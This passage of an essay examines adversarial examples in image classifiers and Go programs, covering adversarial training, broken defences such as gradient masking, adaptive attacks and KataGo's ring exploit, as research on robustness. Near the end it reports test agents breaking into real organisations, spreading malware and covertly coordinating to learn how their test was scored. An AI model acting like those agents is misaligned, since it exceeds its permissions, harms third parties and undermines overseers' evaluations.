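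*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) extends the comparison to people with brain scans of regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. The changes to the images were too small for people to notice. Adversarially trained models of those regions responded along directions like the brain's own, but ordinary models did not. This fits the monkey results, but it concerns models of the scans, not how people judge pictures.

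The newest study, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), found much less agreement. The researchers took two adversarially trained networks and two labels, such as "lion" and "container ship", and searched the output of an image generator for a picture that the first network confidently called a lion and the second a container ship. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 such pictures, with ten people judging each one.

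Each of the four networks agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. These figures are close to 50% partly because of arithmetic. Whenever two networks give opposite answers and there are only two to choose from, every person agrees with exactly one of them, so the average for the pair has to be 50%. The more important result is that no network did better than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated one of the networks judging like a person, it scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The pictures weren't hopelessly ambiguous either, since the majority view of the other people predicted any one person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

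The more informative comparison used 17 other adversarially trained networks that had not been used to make the pictures. On average, their answers matched a given person's 67.3% of the time, while two people's answers matched 81.3% of the time. Networks that were more resistant to attack didn't match people any more often. Adversarial training only constrains a network's answers very close to real photographs, and these pictures were further away. That may be why Gaziv and colleagues, who started from a photograph and moved a limited distance, found much more in common between networks and people.

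### What would decide it

When attackers compute images from other systems, people are fairly clearly harder to fool than ordinary networks. A change of about one step can switch an ordinary network's answer, while people still name the object correctly at 16 steps. Large numbers of people change their answers only when a robust network has visibly redrawn the picture. On photographs, the gap between people and adversarially trained networks is about a factor of two, although those networks still draw the boundaries between categories in different places than people do.

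Attackers can read a network's weights, but none has had that kind of access to a person's brain. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte suggested in 2015 that each of us may have our own adversarial examples, which stay hidden because it is hard to target one observer. Reznik and colleagues say that their experiment can't rule this out. At best, researchers can show people images made to fool networks, and testing a network with images made to fool other networks would understate its vulnerability too.

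The deciding experiment would therefore attack one person's vision the way Guo and colleagues attacked the monkey's neurons. Researchers would build a model of that person's vision, use it to design perturbations, test them on the person, and keep improving the model with the answers. If a change of a few steps made this person call a panda a gibbon, even with unlimited time to look, while everyone else still saw a panda, the other viewers' answers would show that the picture was still of a panda. The critics' first premise would then be false, because someone who understands pandas would have failed just as networks do.

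A result showing no such change would take longer to trust, because the model might have been too crude. In the monkey, the disturbance that Guo and colleagues could cause with the smallest changes grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth as their model improved, so they would have badly underestimated the neurons' sensitivity if they had stopped early. The premise would be fairly safe if improving the model of a person no longer led to smaller changes that fooled people, and the smallest change that fooled them was still far larger than what fools a network.

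## Whether larger and newer systems are still fooled

In 2017, Chollet predicted that more layers and more training data would only superficially relieve the limits of deep learning. In January 2018, Marcus wrote that four years of research had produced no robust solution to fooling images. Both claims can now be checked against later results.

### What adversarial training does and what it costs

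Adversarial training has held up better than any other defence. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe a typical version, which in outline repeats these steps millions of times:

1. Take some training photographs with their labels.
2. Use the gradient to find which way to change each pixel value so that the network's loss goes up, and move every value 2/255 in that direction.
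3. Trim the change so that no value ends up more than 8/255 from where it started.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 ten times.
5. Adjust the weights so that the network labels the original photographs correctly and gives the altered ones the same answers.

Steps 2 and 3 are Goodfellow's one-step recipe, made smaller and repeated:

δ ← clip(δ + (2/255) · sign(∇L), −8/255, +8/255)

Here δ is the change so far, L is the loss, and "clip" is the trimming step. Because of the repeated attacks, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

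Adversarial training also makes a network worse at ordinary photographs. This is to be expected if Ilyas and colleagues are right about useful but fragile patterns, since the training teaches the network to ignore clues that help. Papers on defences seldom say how large the loss is, so *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. They were less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The last figure falls to 14.0 if only exact matches of design are counted. Only two networks beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 of a point.

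How much this matters depends on how often anyone attacks, and on what else one could have used. The best defended network on CIFAR-10 gets 93.68% of ordinary photographs right and 73.71% of attacked ones. An ordinary network that scores 94.78% gets none of the attacked ones right. The share of attacks among the inputs at which the two do equally well is

1.10 / (1.10 + 73.71) ≈ 1.5%

where 1.10 is the difference in ordinary accuracy. But the defended network is much larger and trained on hundreds of millions of extra computer-generated pictures, which hides much of the price. The best ordinary classifier scores 99.5%. If it too gets nothing right under attack, the break-even share is

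5.82 / (5.82 + 73.71) ≈ 7.3%

which is almost exactly the 7.1% that Goodfellow gave for a much weaker defence in 2018.

### The record on small photographs

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs the same set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, on published defences and lowers a score when somebody finds a stronger attack. In its main CIFAR-10 ranking, attackers may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. That is about eight times the change to the panda, on much smaller pictures. These entries show how the best results have moved:

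| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training by Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best of October 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best of 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 network was still first in April 2026. Progress was quick until 2020 and slow afterwards, and the current leader still misreads about one attacked photograph in four. On CIFAR-100 the best known result is much lower, at 42.66% under attack and 75.22% on ordinary photographs, according to RobustBench. Marcus's sentence is still true after twelve years, although the score on the test that researchers have worked on hardest has risen from zero to 74%.

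A network's accuracy on attacked pictures should be compared with human accuracy, which is below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of the research team label the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network got wrong, and the three got about 64% right on average. Assuming people would get all the other pictures right, the human score on the full set of 10,000 would be 90.46%.

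People did badly on the rest partly because the attack had changed what the pictures showed. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of them no longer contained a recognisable example of the labelled object. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, much as with the dog pictures that Gaziv and colleagues altered to look like frogs. With the 727 pictures removed, the network scored 79.49% and the people 96.46%. I estimate the gap at about 17 points, whether or not those pictures are counted. The estimate is based on three people who knew what the study was about, and the attackers designed every picture to fool the network, not people.

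The same researchers tried to forecast the effect of scale by training networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitting curves to the results. The curves level off near 90%, close to the human figure, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That would take 25,000 of the best chips of 2024 roughly 3,000 years. Their best network took more than 10²¹ operations, so the forecast extends the curves about a billionfold beyond anything anyone has tried. I wouldn't rely on the exact number, but the curves suggest that the present method is unlikely to close the gap through scale alone.

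Chollet's forecast therefore does quite well for this kind of scale. Size does help, though. Reznik and colleagues list the scores of the four adversarially trained ImageNet networks that they compared with people. The smallest, with 44.5 million weights, got 42.2% right when attackers could change each value by 4/255, and the two largest, with almost 200 million each, got 60.1% and 62.3%. (The training recipes also differed, so size may not deserve all the credit.)

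### Why defences kept failing

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, has spent years breaking other people's defences. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2024 talk to AI alignment researchers, he estimated that the field had written about 9,000 papers in ten years and said it had made very limited progress on one small problem.

He was puzzled because checking a defence ought to be easy. No automatic procedure can find every bug in an ordinary program, but one more or less exists for neural networks. As he put it, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." An attacker can find a network's errors by following the same gradient that engineers use to train it.

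Carlini's example was a defence from that year's leading computer security conference. The classifier got 92% of ordinary photographs right. When he ran the inventors' own attack on a sample, its accuracy rose to 100%, although an attack is meant to lower accuracy. He changed one character of the code to reverse the attack's direction, and the accuracy fell to 5%.

This is an extreme case of the mistake that Goodfellow and his co-authors at OpenAI described in 2017, in which a defence hides the gradient but leaves the errors in place. Adding randomness can have the same effect. *Position* (2025) describes the result as a game of cat and mouse, in which researchers build a defence against known attacks and someone then finds one it doesn't cover.

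*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added an operation that suppresses small variations in the internal signals of Bartoldson and colleagues' network, and reported a record 75.28% accuracy under attack. An attack adapted to the added operation later reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's 73.71%. Bunzel's comparison, which uses only the standard attacks, still lists the modified network as the most robust. Several other defences on the leaderboard, published in 2019 and 2020, now stand between 0% and 1.35%.

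In his field's defence, Carlini said it may have made its problem too hard by assuming an attacker who knows everything about the network and can change every pixel. But he thought his audience had a harder problem, because an image has a correct label, while nobody can write down a formula for "never explains how to build a bomb". He also argued that it is useful to think about attackers even when the worry is accidents, because a failure that someone can't cause on purpose won't happen by chance.

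### Ensemble everything everywhere

In 2024 the AI researchers Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere" that seemed to break the pattern. It borrowed loosely from biology and required no adversarial training.

The network receives several copies of the same picture at different resolutions, with random noise added. Its designers also attach a small classifier to many of its layers, so that each of these layers produces its own score for every label. A rule called CrossMax combines the scores. It subtracts from each layer's scores the highest score that layer gives to any label, then subtracts from each label's scores the highest score that any layer gives to it. Each label's final score is the third highest that remains. An attacker who drives one or two layers to extreme scores for "car" therefore gains little.

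Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. When they altered a blank picture until the network classified it as a cat with high confidence, something catlike appeared, whereas AlexNet had produced stripes.

Fort argued that the problem is a small version of AI alignment. People have a way of seeing that they can't write down, so engineers try to pass it on through examples. The copy agrees with the original on every ordinary test. The disagreements are too rare to find by chance, but anyone who searches for them finds them at once. Engineers who want to pass on human values face the same difficulty, and Fort concluded that they should practise on vision, which is simpler and has good tests. His argument is close to Davis's about "squiggles", and both apply to machines that learn the wrong concept.

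Two groups tested the defence independently and then published together, as Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The first version of their report was wrong. Its attack ran in stages, and each stage measured the permitted change from the end of the previous one, so the total could reach ten times the limit. Fort found the bug. The corrected attack, which stays within 8/255, still broke most of the defence. Each row of this table adds something to the attack in the row above it, from the 500-step attack on:

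| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as the inventors used it | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| A simple attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Aimed at a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging the gradient over many random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and other tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The large drop in the fourth row shows that CrossMax had mostly been hiding the gradient. When an attacker replaced CrossMax with a plain average, the gradient gave a clear direction to follow, and the resulting pictures also fooled the original network with CrossMax in place. The randomness had also hidden some of the gradient.

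Zhang and colleagues also ran a check that would have revealed the problem earlier. They modified a version of the network so that every picture had an adversarial example nearby, then tried the inventors' attack on it. The attack found one only 60% of the time.

The test used 100 photographs, so the figures could be off by a few points. It also had to use the inventors' released code, which doesn't include the larger networks behind the highest claims, but nothing suggests that those networks hid their gradients any less. The remaining 11% or so is more than an ordinary network manages, but far below what adversarial training achieves.

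The network that produced the catlike pictures still gave wrong answers after changes too small to matter to a person. This may be the most instructive part of the story, because the pictures are what a critic might have asked for and make the network seem to have the concept of a cat. Robust networks usually produce humanlike pictures of this kind, but producing them doesn't guarantee robustness, and Zhang and colleagues point out that an earlier defence had misled people in the same way.

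### Shape, texture and size

There is better news for defenders of scale in a different test. The researchers behind *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), at Google, trained what was then the largest network of its kind on about four billion images. A vision transformer is a network built around self-attention. They tested it with pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a keyboard covered in elephant skin. The score counts only the answers that match one of the two:

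shape preference = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Most networks score between 20% and 30%, and people score 96%. The large transformer scored 87%, and its errors were more like people's than those of any other model in the comparison.

Freiesleben objected that shape should have counted for more than texture in the panda example. By this measure, making networks larger has largely fixed the problem, without anyone giving them a body, common sense or rules. This counts against Chollet's forecast if "superficially" means that bigger networks would go on seeing in the same way.

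Some researchers doubt the measure, though. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that names them in 80% and 20%. In their tests, ordinary convolutional networks that could choose from every label named the shape in only 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. People also found many of the textures hard to make out. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as special training had. The rise from 20–30% to 87% is still real, but it's hard to say how much of it comes from a change in how the network processes images.

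Even a perfect score wouldn't rule out adversarial examples. The test measures which of two clearly visible clues a network relies on, while an attack depends on how far a small change to the image can move the network's output. A network also detects shape with weighted sums of pixel values, so many tiny changes can add up to lower its score for "round ears", just as they did with the made-up panda classifier, without moving the outline.

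Ordinary growth has made networks more accurate and perhaps more humanlike on average, but it has hardly improved their worst-case performance. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares many designs and training methods, reports that AutoAttack reduces accuracy to below 10% in nearly all networks not specially trained for robustness. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) cites work that found no clear causal link between a preference for shape and robustness, though that work tested only a few kinds of corrupted images.

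### Models that take both pictures and words

AlexNet could only choose from a list of labels. Newer models learn from pictures and text together, and a critic might expect the text to help, since much of what people know about pandas is in words. CLIP, a 2021 model that learns to match pictures with captions, is a useful test case because researchers can examine its weights.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how large a part of the space of pictures a network assigns to one concept. For an ordinary classifier they started with random static and altered it until the network was over 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. They did this many times and asked in how many independent directions the results varied:

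d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. If pictures vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, d = 20² / 20 = 20.

The set of photographs of one kind of thing had a dimension, d, of about 10 on CIFAR-10 and about 20 for larger pictures. The set of pictures that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified as a cat had a d of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. CLIP, which takes larger pictures, did no better. For the pictures it matched to a caption, d was over 135,000 out of 150,528, and it was just as high for a caption of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

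A region that extends in nearly every direction passes near almost every picture, which would explain why any photograph is close to the region for every wrong label. In a simplified model with regions shaped like stretched balls, the average squared distance from a random picture to the region fell from about 500 to about 50 as the region went from thin to full. Across 18 networks, those with thinner regions were more robust, as predicted, but even the most robust were far from the figure for photographs.

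The comparison is somewhat biased against the networks. The researchers compared everything a network would call a cat with photographs of cats, but people also recognise cats in cartoons, carvings and images with a lot of static, so the human region must be much larger than the photographs suggest. A search that begins with static and stops at 90% will also tend to find images that still look like static. Neither objection overturns the finding that networks accept a vast number of pictures people would reject, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

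Bartoldson and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 2,629 pictures that had fooled their network. It got 44.12% right, against about 64% for the three people. The pictures were made to fool the network, not GPT-4, so this tested only whether the attack transfers. GPT-4 is also several generations old. Zhang and colleagues mention that the inventors of the defence they had broken used the same idea to make pictures that fool models like GPT-4 without access to their internals.

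Fooling a language model can require neither a gradient nor access to the model. Models got the kiwi problem wrong because of an irrelevant remark about small fruit. Carlini was asked whether language models might be easier to defend, since a text contains perhaps a thousand words from a fixed vocabulary, while a picture contains a million numbers that can vary smoothly. He thought they might be, but worried that nobody would be able to tell whether a defence worked. He said he could judge a defence for an image classifier within two days, but didn't think anyone in the world could do the same for a language model.

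Claims about the newest systems are harder to judge than claims about AlexNet. A company can show that its model now answers the kiwi problem correctly, much as companies patched failures on the prompts that Chollet collected, but this is little evidence that the model will ignore a different irrelevant remark.

### What would show that the flaw is a passing stage

The clearest sign that people had mistaken the immaturity of early networks for a lack of understanding would be robustness that appeared without anyone training for it. For example, as a company built larger and larger models in the ordinary way, their accuracy under attack might rise from near 0% to 20%, then 50%, then 80%. Shape preference has risen somewhat like this with scale, but accuracy under attack hasn't.

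A rise in resistance would mean less if it came from adversarial training. It would support Goodfellow's hope of a repair, but researchers would also have to test changes that the training hadn't covered, such as a sticker, an unusual angle or a few large changes instead of many small ones. If resistance to one kind of change brought resistance to the rest, the case that being fooled is a passing stage would be nearly as strong as if the rise had come without adversarial training.

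Either result would have to hold up when people tried to overturn it, using attacks designed for that system and pictures that independent viewers had checked. On CIFAR-10, that means about 96% accuracy on the pictures that still match their labels. Salvatore and colleagues suggest another sign, which doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. The region for each concept should shrink towards the human one. They found something like this in the most robust networks, but only for the few classes with the thinnest regions, whose pictures also began to make sense to people.

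Models that reason at length before answering should be tested separately. Elsayed and colleagues suspected that people are harder to fool when they have time for a second look, and a model that can go back over a picture has a similar opportunity. A test could give such a model the same altered photographs with more and more time to think, and check whether its errors disappear. The attacker would have to target the whole process, including the second look, because otherwise the extra time might only make the errors harder to find, as CrossMax did.

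## Whether being easy to fool limits what a system can do

Image networks are still easy to fool after more than a decade of attempted repairs. If the critics are right that this shows a lack of understanding, that lack might also limit what such systems can achieve, which would give people less to fear from them. The board game Go is a good test of this reasoning because Go programs play far better than any person, and an opponent can try to trick them without breaking a rule.

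In a 2018 paper, Marcus wrote that he thought deep learning should work best in very stable settings like Go, whose rules never vary, and worse in politics or economics. The record in Go supported him, as the program AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Lee later called such programs an "entity that cannot be defeated". *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) quotes his remark and then describes how an amateur defeated one of these programs.

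### A weak player that beats a champion

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves.

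Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a network solely to beat KataGo. The network started with random weights and played repeatedly against frozen copies of KataGo. It could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but it had no access to the weights. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Because it would have learned little from losing every game, the researchers started it against an early, weak version of KataGo and switched to stronger ones as it began to win.

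The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search, by exploiting something close to a loophole. It got KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well, which ended the game with the attacker ahead under the scoring rules that computers use. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while the result was still open, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

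They trained another attacker against the patched program, and this one won by capturing stones. It beat KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, where they estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

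The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet the attacker is bad at Go. Tony Wang, a member of the team and a novice player, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, in matches recorded on the project's page *Human games*. The attacker was at some disadvantage because it was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of a beginner's.

### The trouble with rings

The capturing attacker builds a group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a closed ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and fills the ring's liberties. A novice can learn to anticipate this. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the ring was captured.

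David Wu, who developed KataGo, has a plausible explanation. In a convolutional network like KataGo's, each point on the board exchanges information only with nearby points at each layer. Such a network could easily count liberties by having each stone add its own to a running total and pass the total to the next stone. Suppose a group has 5 liberties. If its stones form a line, the total stops at 5 when it reaches the end. If they form a ring, the total keeps going round, reaching 10 after two laps and 15 after three. The ring would then look safe even though the opponent could capture it in 5 moves.

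Large rings in danger are rare in ordinary games, so this way of counting almost never causes a problem during training. Marcus's networks learned from even numbers, which fitted two rules equally well, and KataGo seems to have been in nearly the same position. Its training games gave little evidence for counting each liberty once rather than on every lap.

Some direct evidence supports the explanation. Wu edited many positions and checked the network's prediction for each group. The big mistakes appeared when he added the connection that closed a ring, not when he merely surrounded something. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal signals on two boards that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without. The signals were fairly similar until the 26th layer, where a few of them diverged sharply.

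But nobody has worked out the whole mechanism. In the forum discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, RobertJasiek asked how Wu could know that the network had any general idea of living and dead groups, right or wrong. "Definitely it's not proven!" Wu replied. He also said he had tested other programs in about 2020 or 2021 and found the same misjudgements. So at least one expert knew of the weakness before anyone found a way to win with it.

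People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on KGS, a Go website. In the other game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat it after giving it a head start of nine stones. With that advantage, a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

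### Repairs that lasted until the next attacker

In December 2022 KataGo began training on games that started from positions with rings, at first 0.08% of the total. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo searched only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired program, and the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

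Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each. One was KataGo's own repair, which by then had been running for a year or more. For another, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. They also built a new Go program with a vision transformer in place of the convolutional network, since self-attention lets distant parts of the board influence each other directly. This table sets their results beside the earlier ones:

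| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any training on rings | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| The same | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2023, with training on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
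| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

These attackers all captured rings. Another attacker used a different trick to beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits. It got KataGo to give away two stones and then need to take one back, a move forbidden by the rule against repeating an earlier board position. KataGo made this mistake even though its network has an input that marks moves the rule forbids.

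The defences helped somewhat. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Even 512 visits is well above the 64 that Tseng and colleagues take as the threshold for superhuman play. On the project's site, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the 65% win rate against the December 2023 network falls to 27% at 65,536 visits. Press coverage often leaves out the search settings, which makes the defences look less effective than they are.

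Still, KataGo needed fairly little computing to learn to beat each attacker, but the next attacker needed only a different shape of ring to win. People barely notice these differences, which don't make the attack harder for a person to stop. In the nine-round defence, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so an engineer who wanted to cover every variation would use most of the available computing to find attacks.

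The transformer's losses count against the simplest version of Wu's explanation, that the trouble comes from passing information between neighbours. Tseng and colleagues now suspect the training method, because a program that plays only against itself never faces an opponent that targets its weaknesses. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while attackers look for weaknesses. They also say a much deeper transformer might do better.

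A later design gives some support to Wu. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. The network cut an attacking program's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91% and also played better in ordinary games. That is a large improvement, but it was measured against an existing attack. KataGo had already shut out the original attacker entirely, but only until the attacker had more training.

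### No understanding, or understanding with a gap

Marcus took Pelrine's victory as confirmation of an old doubt. In *David beats Go-liath* (February 2023), he wrote that he had always wondered whether AlphaGo "really and deeply understood Go" or relied on massive data without true depth. He also quoted Russell, a co-author of the Go study, who told the Financial Times that people had been "far too hasty" in crediting machines with superhuman intelligence.

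Marcus had made a similar argument about video games in 2018. A widely shared video described a DeepMind program as having realised that the best way to win Breakout, a game of knocking bricks out of a wall, was to dig a tunnel through it. A successor to that program failed when researchers at Vicarious moved the paddle to a different height or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus concluded that such systems have no concept of a wall or a paddle.

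KataGo is a harder case for him. Anyone can make a Breakout program fail by shifting the paddle. But professional Go players had trained with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited its blind spot. Beating KataGo took either a program trained to attack it or a strong player who had studied such a program.

Some people closer to the program describe it more mildly. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* quotes Gleave, whose team now uses the phrase "typically superhuman", and Wu, who calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". On this reading, KataGo understands Go but has a gap in its understanding, as people do.

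Most of the reliable attacks on KataGo relied on rings, which fits the idea of a gap in its understanding quite well. If KataGo had no real grasp of the game, one would expect attackers to find dozens of unrelated tricks. Rings could be so common only because the researchers often started a new attacker from an old one that had already learned to use them. But the attacker that scored 81% started from a version of its predecessor that had not yet learned to use rings, and it came to use them too.

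KataGo's response to correction doesn't fit so well. A person with a gap in their knowledge can usually close it after losing to the same trick once or twice. KataGo trained on rings for more than a year and still lost to a ring that was longer than the earlier ones. It seems to have learned many particular shapes without learning the general rule that each liberty counts once, which a beginner can learn from a sentence. So Marcus has a point about the concept, but "never understood Go" goes too far, because KataGo is better than any person in almost every game where that rule doesn't come up.

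One fair objection to comparing KataGo with people is that nobody has trained an opponent on a human champion's judgement of millions of positions while keeping the champion from learning. Such an opponent might find a weakness. But Pelrine didn't need that kind of access to the program he was playing to win his 14 games, and a champion who lost a few games in the same way would start to avoid rings.

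For years the blind spot had almost no effect on KataGo's results, and then KataGo lost nearly every game against anyone who knew how to exploit it. A weakness of this kind limits what a system can do against an informed opponent, but it is very little evidence of what the system can do otherwise.

### What Chollet said about code

Chollet's 2017 essay on the Keras blog drew a conclusion about what else networks could do. He imagined a company that had collected hundreds of thousands or even millions of product descriptions, along with the source code engineers had written for each. He wrote that even with all this data, nobody could train a deep learning model to read a new description and produce the right code. He thought that anything requiring reasoning or long-term planning was out of reach "no matter how much data you throw at them", and that even learning to sort a list was extremely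 difficult.

The view that being easy to fool limits what a system can do has held up poorly. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with the increase. Many of the tasks are programming tasks.

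The most striking figures come from the companies themselves and deserve more caution. Anthropic (2026) reports in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic sells Claude, and the figure doesn't show who decided what the code should do. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that, by OpenAI's own measurements, people stepped in during more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

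Outside researchers have found smaller effects on finished products. Mert Demirer and his co-authors, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. A product manager can't yet always hand AI a description and leave it to build the product, but this is far from the impossibility Chollet described.

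Chollet has a partial defence. Today's systems trained on vast amounts of text, not only on paired descriptions and code. They also reason at length before answering, and they can run a program, read the error message and try again. Chollet counts adapting during a task as something beyond ordinary deep learning. His claim about the imaginary company's data may therefore still hold. His broader claim about programming holds only if these systems don't count as deep learning, and the part that writes the code is still a large network trained by gradient descent.

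Programming suits a fallible system, because a computer can check much of the work. Suppose a model gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, and the job has 100 steps. The chance that every step is right is

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

If it can run tests that catch nine errors in ten and then fix what they find, the error rate per step falls to 0.1%, and the chance rises to

0.999^100 ≈ 90%

The model makes as many mistakes as before, but fewer of them survive. (Tests mostly cover ordinary use. The finished program might work well for its customers and still have a hole that an intruder could find.)

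The failed forecast about code doesn't count against the argument from fooling images, because it extended to ability a claim that the essay's panda illustrated only about understanding. Writing good code doesn't show that a network's mapping is humanlike, just as beating Lee Sedol doesn't show that a program sees rings of stones as people do.

Like the ARC-AGI scores, however, the failure makes it less likely that absurd mistakes and narrow abilities come from the same deficiency. Critics can still claim that fooled networks lack humanlike concepts, but they need another reason to think that lacking them will keep a system from doing difficult things.

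### Unreliable agents outside their tests

The clearest recent evidence that unreliable systems can have large effects comes from security tests that went wrong. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, the incident that Marcus discussed on PBS. METR's investigators reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 joined the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

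Anthropic disclosed a similar problem that month. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, and a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems.

Marcus may be right that OpenAI's agents weren't very smart, but an intruder that can keep retrying doesn't have to be reliable. A guard who fails one time in ten is useless, because guarding depends on worst-case performance. Much ordinary work falls in between and depends mostly on average performance, as long as somebody can catch the errors. KataGo is superb on average and terrible in the worst case, and whether that is good enough depends on the job.

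The agents in these incidents did unauthorised things while pursuing goals set in their tests, which is a different sort of unreliability from calling a panda a gibbon. As far as the reports show, nobody had misled the agents with doctored inputs, so the incidents aren't evidence that they were easy to fool. The incidents do count against the idea that a system must be dependable, or understand things as people do, before it can cause serious trouble.

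The Go experiments are only weak evidence that people could defeat a dangerous machine by fooling it, as Pelrine defeated KataGo. The attackers could practise on a frozen copy of the program and consult it as often as they liked, but people facing a hostile machine might not have a copy. Without such practice, the attacker trained on KataGo won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are remarkable for a player that loses to novices, but too low to rely on. Pelrine did better against Leela Zero, winning 6 of 9 games at 4,096 visits, because he could adapt the idea to his opponent. When the easily fooled system is a safeguard, as in Gleave's argument about AI checkers, the weakness helps whatever the safeguard is meant to stop.

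Huan Zhang, a computer scientist who commented on the Go results for Scientific American, said they might "superficially suggest" that people will keep important advantages over AI for some time. He thought the more important lesson was that we don't fully understand the systems we build.

### Putting ability and fragility on the same scale

Average and worst-case performance need separate measurements, and researchers have rarely made both on the same series of systems. Tseng and colleagues recommend measuring both in other fields as AI becomes superhuman there. A useful measure would be the compute needed for a successful attack as a share of the compute used to train the target. In Go, this was about 14% for the original KataGo, 6% for the trick with the two stones and 26% for the last attacker in the nine-round defence. If the share rose steadily as average performance improved, being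 easy to fool would seem to be a limit that systems gradually overcome as they become more capable. If it stayed near these levels while systems did increasingly difficult things, capability and vulnerability would be largely independent.

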